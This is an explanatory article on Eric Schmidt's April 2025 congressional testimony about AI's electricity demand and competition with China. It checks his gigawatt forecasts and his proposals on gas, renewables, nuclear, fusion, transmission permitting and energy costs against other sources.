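# Eric Schmidt's April 2025 testimony to Congress on AI, energy and China

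## The hearing, the witness and what he asked for

On 9 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, testified to the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce about artificial intelligence (AI), electricity and China. He argued that AI would need far more electricity than the United States was preparing to supply. He also argued that the country had to reach superintelligence, by which he meant intelligence higher than that of humans, before China did. The hearing lasted almost four and a half hours.

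Before the hearing, Schmidt submitted an eight-page statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). At the hearing he spoke for five minutes and then took questions, all of which is transcribed in the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). His written and spoken testimony differ a good deal. He gave his best-known figures for electricity demand only at the hearing, and his main proposal for reorganizing the government appears only in the written statement.

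### How the hearing came about

The idea for the hearing came from the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. Guthrie (2025), in his *Opening Statement*, traced it to an event at the Library of Congress where Schmidt had presented his book *Genesis*. Guthrie thought all of Congress should hear the presentation, and arranged for his full committee to hear from Schmidt instead. He described *Genesis* as a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. According to Princeton University (2024), it has a third author, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, and came out in November 2024, after Kissinger's death.

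Guthrie told Schmidt that the talk and the book had given him "a sense of mission" for his time as chairman. He summed up their message as a contest between the United States and China that mattered as much as the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency. People in the industry had told him that America already had the brainpower and capital for AI but lacked the energy and the right regulation.

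The committee usually does this kind of work in subcommittees. Guthrie brought in the full membership partly because AI cut across everything the committee oversees, including energy, telecommunications, privacy and health care. He also wanted an energy policy and a regulatory framework that most members of both parties could accept, because investors had told him they could not plan around rules that change every two to four years.

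Three other witnesses sat beside Schmidt:

- Manish Bhatia ran global operations at Micron, the only American maker of memory chips, and wanted Congress to extend an expiring tax credit for chip factories.
- David Turk had been deputy secretary of energy under President Biden and was now at Columbia University. He wanted Congress to keep its existing tax credits, grants and loans for new power.
- Alexandr Wang had founded Scale AI, which supplies data to AI laboratories and to the government. He asked for a national reserve of government data and a single federal standard for AI.

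The four witnesses agreed on the main points. When Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether any of them doubted the need for a large increase in energy of all types, none did. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chairman had built the hearing around Schmidt's thesis and three of the four had money in AI, chips or energy. No witness was there to argue that the forecasts might be too high, although Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that the committee needed to better understand how much demand would grow.

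### Schmidt's career and his interests

Schmidt was Google's chief executive and later its executive chairman. He still held that post in 2017, when Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar systems. He told the committee, with some amusement, that he had not noticed the paper when it appeared.

His authority in Washington comes from a later role as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it on AI and defense. In 2021, the year the commission made its main recommendations, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan organization concerned with America's long-term position in AI. The prepared statement describes the project as a continuation of the commission's work, and Guthrie introduced him as the project's chair.

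He also had investments that bore on his advice, and he mentioned several of them without being pressed. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about Commonwealth Fusion, a company in her district that is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Schmidt replied that he had invested in it and was also chairman of a West Coast competitor, which he did not name. Later, while calling for changes to the rules for the final stage of drug trials, he said he was involved with a startup, also unnamed, that uses AI to simplify those trials.

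The fusion holdings matter most. In his prepared statement, Schmidt urged the United States to declare fusion a national priority, with "targeted investments", but did not mention that he stood to gain. At the hearing he called for much more federal money for fusion research, adding that everyone he had hired at his own company came from the national laboratories. But he also gave a timeline that an investor trying to promote his company would be unlikely to choose. He said in his opening remarks that fusion would not arrive soon enough to solve the problem at hand, and later put abundant fusion power at 2040 to 2045.

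No one at the hearing mentioned that in March 2025, a month earlier, Schmidt had become chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. In the space section of his prepared statement, he asked for "significant federal investment" in space infrastructure and for policies that favor commercial space companies, without saying that he ran one. The omission does not make the advice wrong, and his new job was public knowledge. But a member who had only the statement and Guthrie's introduction to go on would have taken that section for the view of a policy organization.

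### Three requests and a council

In his spoken statement, Schmidt said the industry needed three things: high-skills immigration, "light touch" regulation aimed at the risk that AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and, most of all, energy. He said it needed energy soon and "in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever". Although he testified as the head of a nonprofit, he presented these as the industry's requests to legislators and said "we" throughout.

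On energy, Schmidt wanted the federal government to override some state and local rules that slow the building of power lines. He also wanted new power plants connected to the grid faster. On immigration, he argued that advanced AI is largely mathematics, that few people in the world can do it, and that those whom America turns away will do it elsewhere.

Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, asked Schmidt what a light touch meant. Schmidt said the government should know, at the classified level, what China is doing, and that an agreement to keep it aware of what American companies were doing would "probably" be good. Turk wanted to go further and require experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to vet powerful models before release.

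Schmidt's prepared statement has a different emphasis. In it he listed areas for federal investment, including the grid, energy storage and cybersecurity, and proposed a new institution called the Technology Competitiveness Council. He made no request on immigration, though he credited America's lead partly to its ability to attract talent from abroad.

The council would be a small body inside the White House, ideally led by the vice president. It would identify the most important emerging technologies, draw up national plans for them, coordinate federal agencies and keep company leaders closely involved. Schmidt cited as a precedent the Space Force, the military branch that grew out of planning in the vice president's office during Donald Trump's first term. The commission had recommended such a council in 2021. Schmidt complained that four years later it "still does not exist" and said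 China was "out-organizing" the United States.

Schmidt did not mention the council aloud, and no member asked about it. Two Democrats, Doris Matsui and Lizzie Fletcher, used a nearby passage of his prepared statement to criticize the administration's treatment of researchers. The passage was about what Schmidt calls innovation power, the collaboration of government, industry and universities.

No council of that name followed. The closest equivalent was the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October 2026. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton also took charge of broader White House discussions of technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta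 (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force resembles Schmidt's proposal in some ways. It gathers senior officials around the president to deal with AI, and the vice president belongs to it. But Schmidt wanted the vice president to lead, while Vance is only a member, and the force's head already runs the intelligence agencies. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force also has no statutory authority. Schmidt had not asked for a statute, but without one a later president could drop the force as easily as Trump set it up. It is too early to tell whether the force will write the national plans Schmidt had in mind or settle disputes between agencies.

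### The politics of the day

Guthrie had hoped for consensus, but the hearing came in a bad week for it. Trump had just imposed sweeping tariffs, and the markets were falling. Micron was adding a tariff surcharge to some of its products starting that morning, according to a Reuters article that DeGette put into the record. House Republicans were about to vote on a budget resolution, which Pallone warned would open the way to repealing tax credits for new electricity generation. The administration was also cutting research funds and federal staff. Trump had signed orders to keep aging coal plants open the afternoon before the hearing.

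Democrats returned to these subjects all day, and Schmidt often agreed with them. He told Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, that tariffs are tax increases, which slow progress and lead to inflation. He defended renewable energy and called the damage to universities profound. Schmidt also gave Republicans answers they could use. He wanted more natural gas and more pipelines, blamed overregulation for Europe's weak growth, and said yes when Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota asked whether the country should stop retiring existing power plants.

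Late in the hearing, Schmidt said that cuts to the national laboratories' fusion program would be "horrific". Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, then lost patience with the Republicans. He told them that their own witnesses were telling them to reverse the administration's course, and that Republicans "remain silent week after week". Guthrie cut him off because his time had run out.

Chairman Guthrie returned to this point a little later, when Russell Fry of South Carolina gave him the last seconds of his time. Guthrie said he had invited Schmidt to tell members what they needed to hear, not as a Republican witness, and that all of them had probably heard things that did not fit their ideology.

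That is a fair description of the testimony, but it doesn't quite answer Menendez, who was complaining about what Republicans did with the advice. *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce majority's account of the day, partly supports his complaint. It quotes four Republicans, including Guthrie, and no Democrats, and it omits Schmidt's remarks on tariffs, immigration and research. It quotes two of Schmidt's answers, one of which is about the backlog in natural gas turbines. That quotation ends with his remark that gas is the best source of power in certain situations. In the committee's transcript, he immediately goes on to recommend that America take advantage of cheap Chinese solar panels and "just buy them".

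### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Schmidt gave his electricity figures in gigawatts. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is a unit of power, the rate at which something produces or uses electricity. Turk gave his figures as a share of the country's annual electricity use, which is an amount of energy and is usually measured in terawatt-hours.

One of Micron's planned chip factories shows how gigawatts relate to terawatt-hours. Bhatia said that each full-scale factory would run day and night all year and draw about 400 megawatts, or 0.4 gigawatts. A year has 8,760 hours, so the factory would use 0.4 × 8,760 = 3,504 gigawatt-hours, or about 3.5 terawatt-hours. If it ran at full power for only half of those hours, it would use half as much energy, but the grid would still have to be able to deliver 0.4 gigawatts whenever the machines were on. Converting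 a forecast in gigawatts into a share of the nation's electricity therefore requires assumptions about how many hours a year the data centers will run and how much of their full power they will draw.

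## How much electricity he said AI would need

Schmidt gave the committee seven estimates of AI's electricity needs, two in his prepared statement and five in his spoken testimony. Some are for a single site and others are for a whole industry.

| Figure | Where he gave it | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10" | Prepared statement | Single data centers under discussion |
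| Potentially 100 times more energy | Prepared statement | "The future of computation", with no date or starting point |
| 10 GW | Opening remarks | Single data centers that people are planning |
| From 3 to 99 percent of total generation | Opening remarks | The industry's share, according to "many people", with no date |
| 29 GW by 2027 and "67 more" by 2030 | Opening remarks | Additional power for data centers, with no country named |
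| 5 GW | Answer to Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat | What data centers need |
| About 90 GW in three to five years | Answer to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat | What the United States needs to keep its lead |

Schmidt's written and spoken figures for single sites agree, but the plans sounded firmer when he spoke than in writing, where he mentioned only "discussions". Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, said that power agreements already signed would bring all the data centers in central Ohio, one of the country's largest clusters, to 5 GW by 2030. A single 10 GW site would draw twice that. Schmidt replied that the centers Balderson was describing were ten times larger than anything he had built at Google.

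### Where the 29 and 67 gigawatts came from

Schmidt called the 29 and 67 GW the estimate he thought most likely but did not name its source, which was probably Goldman Sachs. The bank put the power used by data centers worldwide at about 55 GW and expected it to reach 84 GW by 2027, a rise of 29 GW. According to GIXtools' *AI driving a 165% rise in data center power demand by 2030*, the bank also expected about 122 GW of capacity to be online by the end of 2030, which is 67 GW more than the same 55 GW.

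If that is the source, Schmidt misread it. The 67 GW is the whole rise to 2030 and already includes the 29 GW, so the years after 2027 add 38 GW, not 67 GW. The forecast also covers the whole world, while Schmidt was asking Congress for more power in the United States. The 67 GW figure is itself slightly off, because it subtracts power in use from capacity. The American Public Power Association, describing the same forecast, gives current capacity as 59 GW, which would make the rise 63 GW.

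Goldman attributed 14 percent of the 55 GW and 27 percent of the 84 GW to AI, or about 8 GW growing to 23 GW. AI therefore accounts for roughly half of the 29 GW increase, and ordinary cloud computing for most of the rest.

As Schmidt stated them, the two numbers add up to 96 GW. That may be where he got the 90 GW figure he gave Ocasio-Cortez, which this time was explicitly for the United States. When she asked whether he meant AI data centers, he answered only "For the United States". She then treated the whole 90 GW as electricity for AI.

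McGeady (2025) had reached a similar number for AI alone. In a Center for Strategic and International Studies report that the committee put into the record, he forecast that American AI data centers would grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. The rival forecasts in his table varied widely. RAND, a research organization, expected AI data centers worldwide to need 327 GW by 2030, well over twice what Goldman expected for data centers of every kind.

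### The 99 percent problem

Running all year, 96 GW would produce 96 × 8.76 = 841 terawatt-hours. Two figures from the hearing give the national total needed to turn that into a share. McGeady's table gives Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that American data centers drew 20 GW in 2023, or about 175 terawatt-hours over the year. *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* puts their share of the country's electricity use that year at 4.4 percent, so the country used about 4,000 terawatt-hours. Turk's full statement mentions a forecast of 3 percent growth in electricity sales for 2025, which would hardly change the result.

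Schmidt's 96 GW would equal about a fifth of the nation's electricity. The share is still about a fifth if we add the data centers that already existed and increase the national total to match.

The 99 percent figure cannot describe the same forecast, and can hardly describe any forecast. If all other electricity use stayed at its current level, data centers would have to use 99 times as much as everyone else combined to reach 99 percent.

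The official transcript from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce prints "3 percent to 99 percent". *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025), a lightly edited version on Tech Policy Press, has the same wording but advises readers to check the audio before quoting. Futurism's *Power Hungry* quoted the 99 percent figure without questioning it. TechBriefly's *AI could consume 99% electricity, ex-Google CEO warns* (2025) reported it as 99 percent of the world's electricity, though Schmidt had said only "total generation".

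Schmidt probably meant 9 percent, and either he misspoke or the transcriber misheard him. The evidence for this is circumstantial but good. Later in the hearing, Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, told Schmidt that data centers could use upwards of 9 percent of American electricity by about 2030. That matches the highest of four scenarios for 2030 in the Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence*, which gives shares of 4.6, 5.0, 6.8 and 9.1 percent. The highest scenario assumes that data-center demand grows 15 percent a year, with AI spreading fast and efficiency improving little. Latitude Media's *Bad data means bad predictions* reports that estimates at another House hearing ran from 9 to 12 percent. Schmidt attributed his figure to "many people", which also fits 9 percent, a figure many people were citing.

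No member questioned the 99 percent figure. When Ocasio-Cortez asked Schmidt to repeat what he had said about the scale of demand, he answered in gigawatts and omitted the percentage. The committee published the transcript without correcting the figure. The only correction that circulated came from a social-media user, festal, who withdrew a post based on the Futurism article and said the real figure was 9 percent. Festal quoted the Tech Policy Press transcript as evidence, giving the number as 9, but that transcript has 99. Which number Schmidt said would have to be checked against the recording.

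### A more careful forecast

Turk gave a better-documented range from a Berkeley Lab estimate, which he called the most rigorous available. It projected that data centers' share of the country's electricity use would rise from 4.4 percent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Turk added in writing that not all of this was for AI, since data centers are also used to mine cryptocurrency and stream Netflix.

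The top of that range, 12 percent, is a little over half the one-fifth share that Schmidt's 96 GW implies. But much of the gap comes from counting the 96 GW at full power all year. McGeady's table also lists Berkeley Lab's 2028 forecast in gigawatts, as 74 to 132. Running at full power all year, 132 GW of data centers would use 1,156 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of national use. The lab's two sets of figures are consistent only if data centers draw about half their maximum power on average. On that assumption, Schmidt's 96 GW would be closer to a tenth of the nation's electricity than a fifth.

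His 90 GW still looks high compared with forecasts for the whole economy. Turk reported that in two years planners had raised their five-year forecast of growth in total demand from 23 to 128 GW. If Schmidt was right, data centers would account for 70 percent of that growth, leaving 38 GW for the new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating that Turk also expected.

National percentages also don't show how unevenly data centers are spread. EPRI estimated that fifteen states had about 80 percent of the data center load in 2023, with Virginia first. In a later assessment, EPRI found that data centers could use more than 20 percent of the electricity in seven more states by 2030, including Oregon, Iowa and Nevada.

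### Reasoning models and the case for efficiency

Schmidt expected such growth because, he told Ocasio-Cortez, the industry was moving from the ChatGPT she knew to reasoning systems, which go "back and forth and back and forth". Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers straight away, a reasoning model first generates a long stretch of intermediate work, in which it may try an approach, check it and start again. Every extra word takes computation.

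Schmidt called this reinforcement learning, but that term refers to a training method in which a model attempts problems many times and developers strengthen whatever leads to good answers. That method also takes a lot of computation, so his imprecise use of the term does not weaken his argument.

The figure of "potentially 100x more energy" in the prepared statement may have a similar origin. Robert Latta told the hearing that the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had recently said the computation required was easily 100 times greater. But 100 times the computation takes 100 times the energy only if chips and software become no more efficient. If all American data centers used 100 times as much electricity as they did in 2023, they would use 17,500 terawatt-hours a year, more than four times what the entire country uses.

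Several people at the hearing brought up efficiency. Tonko complained that Congress rarely discussed how to make AI fit the electricity system. Bhatia told him that a new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months and does the same work with less power. He also said that Micron's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors, uses 30 percent less power than its competitor's. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wondered whether handheld devices could do some of the calculations. Ocasio-Cortez said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported using 50 to 75 percent less energy, and that gas prices fell 8 percent after its announcement.

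These savings are real but small next to the growth Schmidt described. Memory is only one part of a server, so a 30 percent saving there is a smaller saving for the whole server. Phones can run small models, but large-scale training and the heaviest reasoning would stay in data centers. DeepSeek's 75 percent saving is the most serious objection, because it would let a company do the same work with a quarter of the electricity. But the company could instead do four times the work with the same electricity, and companies racing to build better models have a strong reason to choose that.

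Another of Schmidt's claims has held up less well because chatbots have become more efficient. Ocasio-Cortez read him a line from his article for Project Syndicate, a commentary site, which said that a ChatGPT query takes ten times as much electricity as a conventional web search. Google's estimate for a search, published in 2009, was about 0.3 watt-hours, so the claim implies about 3 watt-hours per query. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24. Those are the companies' own figures, and the one for search is old. Still, they suggest that an ordinary chatbot query now takes about as much electricity as a search once did. A long reasoning task can take many times more, so total demand will not necessarily fall just because a typical query uses less electricity.

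### Demand since the hearing

Total demand has grown faster than some forecasters expected. S&P Global (2026) reported that the grid supplied American data centers with about 64.4 GW in 2025, up 25 percent in a year and above the 58 GW its analysts had forecast that June. They now expect 183.2 GW by 2030, up from the 117.1 GW they expected a year earlier. These forecasts show no sign that DeepSeek's methods will reduce the industry's need for power.

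Goldman Sachs put American demand in 2025 at 31 GW, less than half of S&P Global's 64.4 GW. Part of the difference is that S&P Global includes cryptocurrency mining. Its figure is also probably closer to the most that data centers can draw than to their average use. If they had drawn 64.4 GW all year, they would have used about 14 percent of the country's electricity, three times their share in 2023.

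Goldman's figure of 31 GW is an average, so it is easier to convert to annual use. It comes to about 270 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly 7 percent of national use. Goldman gives a lower share, 4.1 percent, because it compares data centers with the country's peak demand on summer days, when air conditioning raises other electricity use.

The bank expects American demand to reach 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. That two-year rise of 35 GW in the United States alone would exceed the 29 GW that Schmidt seems to have taken from a forecast for the whole world. S&P Global now expects a rise of almost 120 GW between 2025 and 2030, which supports his 90 GW as a forecast. Government researchers have also raised their estimates. In June 2026, Pallone's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) cited a new Berkeley Lab report that data centers may use more than 15 percent of the nation's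 electricity.

But most of this growth has yet to happen. American data centers added 6.4 GW of capacity in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, according to Goldman figures published by the American Public Power Association. A single 10 GW site like those Schmidt described would exceed all the capacity added in 2025. Developers have scheduled another 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 95 GW. Goldman's forecast of 66 GW in use assumes that developers finish on time and that the centers draw 70 percent of their capacity.

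Developers have scheduled more than four times as much new capacity for 2027 as they added in 2025. If they add only as much in 2027 as they have planned for 2026, capacity will reach about 72 GW and demand about 51 GW. Demand would then be about 20 GW higher than in 2025, a large increase but less than Schmidt's 29 GW.

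## Where the power would come from, and who would pay

Schmidt answered most questions about supply with "more of everything", but he ranked the sources when members pushed him. He expected natural gas and renewables to be the main sources for the next few years and wanted gas to replace coal. Small nuclear reactors would follow, and fusion would eventually replace gas.

In his prepared statement, Schmidt asked for advanced nuclear power and set the goal of making energy "nearly free" for Americans. He did not mention natural gas, coal or permitting there, but members asked him about all three at the hearing.

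### Gas, sun and batteries

In his opening remarks, Schmidt described the current model as renewables plus gas "peaker plants", which operators start when demand is high or when wind and sun fall short. He thought the country would probably have to follow that model.

John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, reminded Schmidt that he had once supported moving away from fossil fuels and asked what had changed. Schmidt said the country had no choice and that renewables might get it 25 or 30 percent of the way. Joyce suggested that renewables cannot provide baseload power, the steady supply that data centers need. "Not correct," Schmidt replied. He said renewables with batteries now cost about as much as new gas, partly because demand for gas had risen so much.

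A 1 GW data center running only on solar would need about 4 GW of panels, because panels deliver about a quarter of their rated power on average. That fraction is a rough estimate from a federal forecast Turk quoted, which had developers adding 32 GW of solar capacity in 2025 and solar output rising by 73 terawatt-hours, the output of 8.3 GW running all year. To get through a 14-hour winter night, the data center would also need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 3.5 GW of the usual four-hour batteries. A company could build that, but covering a cloudy week with batteries would take many times more storage, and a gas plant that seldom runs would do it much more cheaply.

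Schmidt's mix of gas and renewables makes sense, but he overstated progress on storage when he told Representative Julie Fedorchak that the problem "has largely been solved". Batteries can move solar power from the afternoon to the evening, though in his prepared statement he called for significant investment in long-duration storage.

Fedorchak had been a utility regulator, and in February she had launched a House working group on AI and energy, according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). She asked Turk whether his claim that solar and wind were cheapest included the cost of transmission and backup plants. He said planners had to think about the whole grid, but did not say that his claim included those costs. Then she asked the panel why Washington should subsidize power that operators cannot dispatch, when every grid operator at a hearing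 the week before had asked for dispatchable power.

Schmidt answered that oil and gas have subsidies too, so renewables might as well keep theirs, and that storage makes renewables dispatchable. The oil and gas comparison is an argument about fairness and doesn't answer her question. Storage does, but only for projects that include batteries, and the tax credits also went to solar farms without them.

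Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, thought investors had already chosen nuclear and gas to power AI. He cited $1.6 billion to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and $10 billion for a gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, and said barely any AI money was going to wind, solar or batteries. Turk told the committee that renewables and storage would make up 93 percent of the capacity added to the grid in 2025. Weber was describing a few large deals for data centers, while Turk's figure covered the whole country. Measuring capacity also overstates how much renewables and storage contribute, since solar panels produce on average a quarter of what their capacity would allow and batteries don't generate electricity.

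Scott Peters's better argument was that solar is faster. He said an energy company had told him that a new gas plant now takes five years, largely because of a turbine shortage, while solar takes less than one.

### Coal plants and their sites

Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, defended a coal plant in his district that opened in 2012 and was underused and under pressure to close early. He argued that customers pay for a power plant over decades, so if this one closes they will be paying for it and its replacement at the same time. Schmidt, who grew up in the area, said regulation would push coal out in the long run because it is much dirtier than gas. For the time being, he wanted to know why the grid was not using all the power the plant could produce.

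He also told Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that it probably made sense to replace that state's coal plants with gas. That is hard to reconcile with his "yes" to Fedorchak on keeping existing plants open, unless he meant that coal should stay until the gas plants are ready. Evans asked about that interim period, given the wait for turbines, and Schmidt said he was not expert enough to give a precise answer.

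The Trump administration chose to keep coal plants running. In May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to stop the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan from closing. Griffith had warned that customers pay when a plant closes early, but keeping an old one open can cost them money too. Running Campbell cost its owner a net $29 million in little more than five weeks, and federal regulators let the owner recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest.

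Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, said 100 to 200 closed fossil-fuel plants still had their transmission lines, and he proposed building small modular reactors at those sites. Reusing the lines is a good idea whatever the fuel. At Homer City, the site of a retired coal plant, developers plan up to 4.5 GW of gas generation.

### Small reactors and the radiation limit

Schmidt called small reactors "the right answer" because factories can build them in volume, but the United States had none in use. Palmer thought they were the quickest way to meet demand and said GE Hitachi could build one in about three years. Five days before the hearing, Canada's regulator licensed construction of that company's design at Darlington, Ontario, about two and a half years after the application. Ontario has budgeted 20.9 billion Canadian dollars for four of these reactors, which would together produce 1.2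 GW, less than a quarter of what Schmidt said a data center needs.

American technology companies have been signing deals with nuclear reactor developers. *Opening Statement of Energy Subcommittee Chairman Randy Weber*, a speech from June 2025, lists Amazon's investment of more than $300 million in X-energy, Google's agreement to buy 500 MW from Kairos Power, and an agreement for up to 12 GW between Oklo and the data-center company Switch. Google's purchase would supply a tenth of the power for a 5 GW site, and Oklo had not yet built a reactor.

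Schmidt told Palmer that even "fast" approval takes 12 years, which is too long for licensing alone. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of the first American small modular reactor design and had it by January 2023. Kairos needed a little over two years, from 2021 to 2023, to get permission to build a test reactor in Tennessee. Twelve years is plausible only for the whole path from a company's first talks with the regulator to a working plant. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. Ten months after its design was certified, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled what would have been its first plant, after the expected price of the power rose by about half.

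He also blamed a radiation standard that regulators set 30 or 40 years ago "below natural radiation". He was right that the limit is lower than natural exposure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the dose a plant may give a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year, and the average American receives about 3 from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays. But the limit applies only to the radiation the plant adds. Someone who received the maximum would get about 4 millisieverts a year instead of 3. A limit on added exposure can sensibly be lower than the background, so the comparison does not show that the standard is a mistake.

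The commission assumes that even the smallest radiation dose adds some cancer risk, in proportion to its size, and requires operators to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can. Critics have a better case against the rules when they argue that this requirement has no natural stopping point and adds cost for benefits too small to measure. Defenders point to large studies of nuclear workers, which found that cancer risk rises with dose even at low levels.

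In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to reconsider that assumption and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Congress had already told it to speed up licensing in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which Turk praised at the hearing.

### Fusion and the climate argument

Schmidt described two kinds of fusion machine to Robert Menendez. A tokamak uses magnets to hold gas so hot that it would melt the walls. A pulsed machine repeatedly squeezes its fuel with a magnetic field and draws electricity each time. He expected several companies to demonstrate their machines by about 2030, but a typical machine would produce 400 MW, so supplying the 90 GW he cited would take 225 of them. He did not expect abundant fusion power before 2040 to 2045, because of the number of machines needed and the number of electricians available.

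The long wait matters for his argument about climate change. Guthrie asked how the country could use every energy source and still deal with climate change. Schmidt agreed that climate change was real, but said the country should build what it can now "because the future will be so much cleaner" once AI discovers new materials and energy sources.

Schmidt told Paul Tonko that energy infrastructure lasts 40 years, so a gas plant that opens in 2030 could run until 2070, decades after fusion is supposed to be abundant. If gas supplied all of Schmidt's 90 GW and data centers drew half of that on average, they would use 394 terawatt-hours a year. At about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit nearly 160 million tonnes a year, or about 3 percent of what the United States now emits from energy. The figure would be lower if renewables supplied some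 of the power, and higher if methane leaks were counted. Peters said he would gladly work with Republicans on gas if they agreed to regulate those leaks.

Schmidt's bet would succeed only if AI cut emissions by more than that. He gave modest evidence, telling Russell Fry that Google's AI had beaten the company's own engineers by 15 percent at running its data centers. In Google's 2016 announcement of that result, the 15 percent was a reduction in overhead, the electricity used for cooling and other support rather than for the computers. Overhead was about a tenth of the electricity Google's data centers used, so the saving was less than 2 percent of the total.

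AI may well do much more for clean energy than that. But discovery accounts for only part of the delay, as Schmidt's remark about electricians shows, and AI can also help oil and gas producers, as Weber pointed out. Schmidt proposed nothing that would make gas plants close once something cleaner was available, so he gave a reason to hope for lower emissions later but no plan for achieving them.

### Queues and power lines

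Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, its developer must apply to the grid operator and join the interconnection queue. Engineers then study whether the extra power would overload any lines or equipment, usually for a group of projects at once, and estimate what upgrades each developer must pay for. Some developers drop out when they see the estimate. The engineers may then have to redo the study for those who remain, because the upgrades and their shares of the cost have changed. The remaining developers sign an agreement and wait for the upgrades.

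Troy Balderson said projects in some regions wait in the queue for five years. Schmidt called the delays "crazy" because these developers have the money and can build the plants. Developers could avoid the queue by putting a power plant beside the data center. Schmidt told Tonko this was ideal but thought it impractical for a 5 GW site, and he told Fry it was not particularly efficient.

Data centers have to wait for connections too, and states and utilities have mostly set the terms. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting electricity users above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. Under his proposal, these users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and those willing to cut their use when power is short would get faster connection studies. That December the commission ordered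 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants.

Long transmission lines take longer still. Schmidt said they take 18 years on average, which was why he wanted the federal government to preempt state and local rules. A more usual estimate is ten years, and 18 is close to the worst cases, such as SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona that took 17 years from proposal to construction.

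The example discussed at the hearing was another of the worst cases, the Boardman to Hemingway line, which would run about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said it would let the Pacific Northwest and the mountain states use each other's spare power. The Pacific Northwest needs the most power in winter, for heating, but its dams produce the most when the snow melts. The mountain states need the most in summer, for irrigation and air conditioning. Manish Bhatia, whose company Micron is building a chip factory in Boise, said the project had been in planning for almost 20 years, had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in permitting and had not even started.

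He blamed the overlap of state and federal rules, but the federal government was responsible for more of the project's delay than his account suggests. Idaho Power applied to cross federal land in 2007, and the Bureau of Land Management took until 2017 to approve the route. Oregon approved it in 2022, and opponents then lost in the state's supreme court. If the federal government had overruled Oregon, it could have saved about the last five years, but not the first ten. Construction began in mid-2025, a few months after the hearing.

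Preemption would help more where a state refuses a power line that mainly benefits its neighbors. Federal regulators can already approve an interstate gas pipeline over a state's objections. They have only a narrow version of that authority for power lines. Congress created it in 2005, and it has yet to produce a line.

The Energy Permitting Reform Act, which Turk, Peters and Schrier recommended, would have strengthened it, but the bill died in the Senate at the end of 2024. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them. That might have shortened the ten years that the Boardman to Hemingway line spent waiting for federal approval. The bill would not let federal regulators overrule a state.

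### Household bills

Turk warned that repealing two tax credits for new power plants would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year, and more than $400 in six states, including Texas and New York. The range came from Energy Innovation, a think tank that favors clean energy. Turk also cited the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which expected a cost of $111 to $184 by 2030 and $277 to $371 by 2035. Rhodium's figures include the effect of weaker pollution rules, such as those for cars, so they do not confirm his. Neither estimate counts what the credits cost taxpayers, the subject of a Cato Institute report that the committee put into the record.

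Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, gave a much larger number, saying tariffs would add $3,800 a year to Americans' utility bills. That was the Yale Budget Lab's estimate of what tariffs would cost a household across everything it buys.

Congress partly repealed the credits Turk wanted to keep. Under the budget law of July 2025, wind and solar projects can claim the credits only if they started construction by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027. Batteries, nuclear and geothermal plants remain eligible for the full credits if construction starts by the end of 2033, though the law restricts Chinese involvement. This split is close to Fedorchak's distinction between power that operators can dispatch and power they cannot. Turk's estimate assumed that both credits would disappear for every technology, so it probably overstates the effect of this law.

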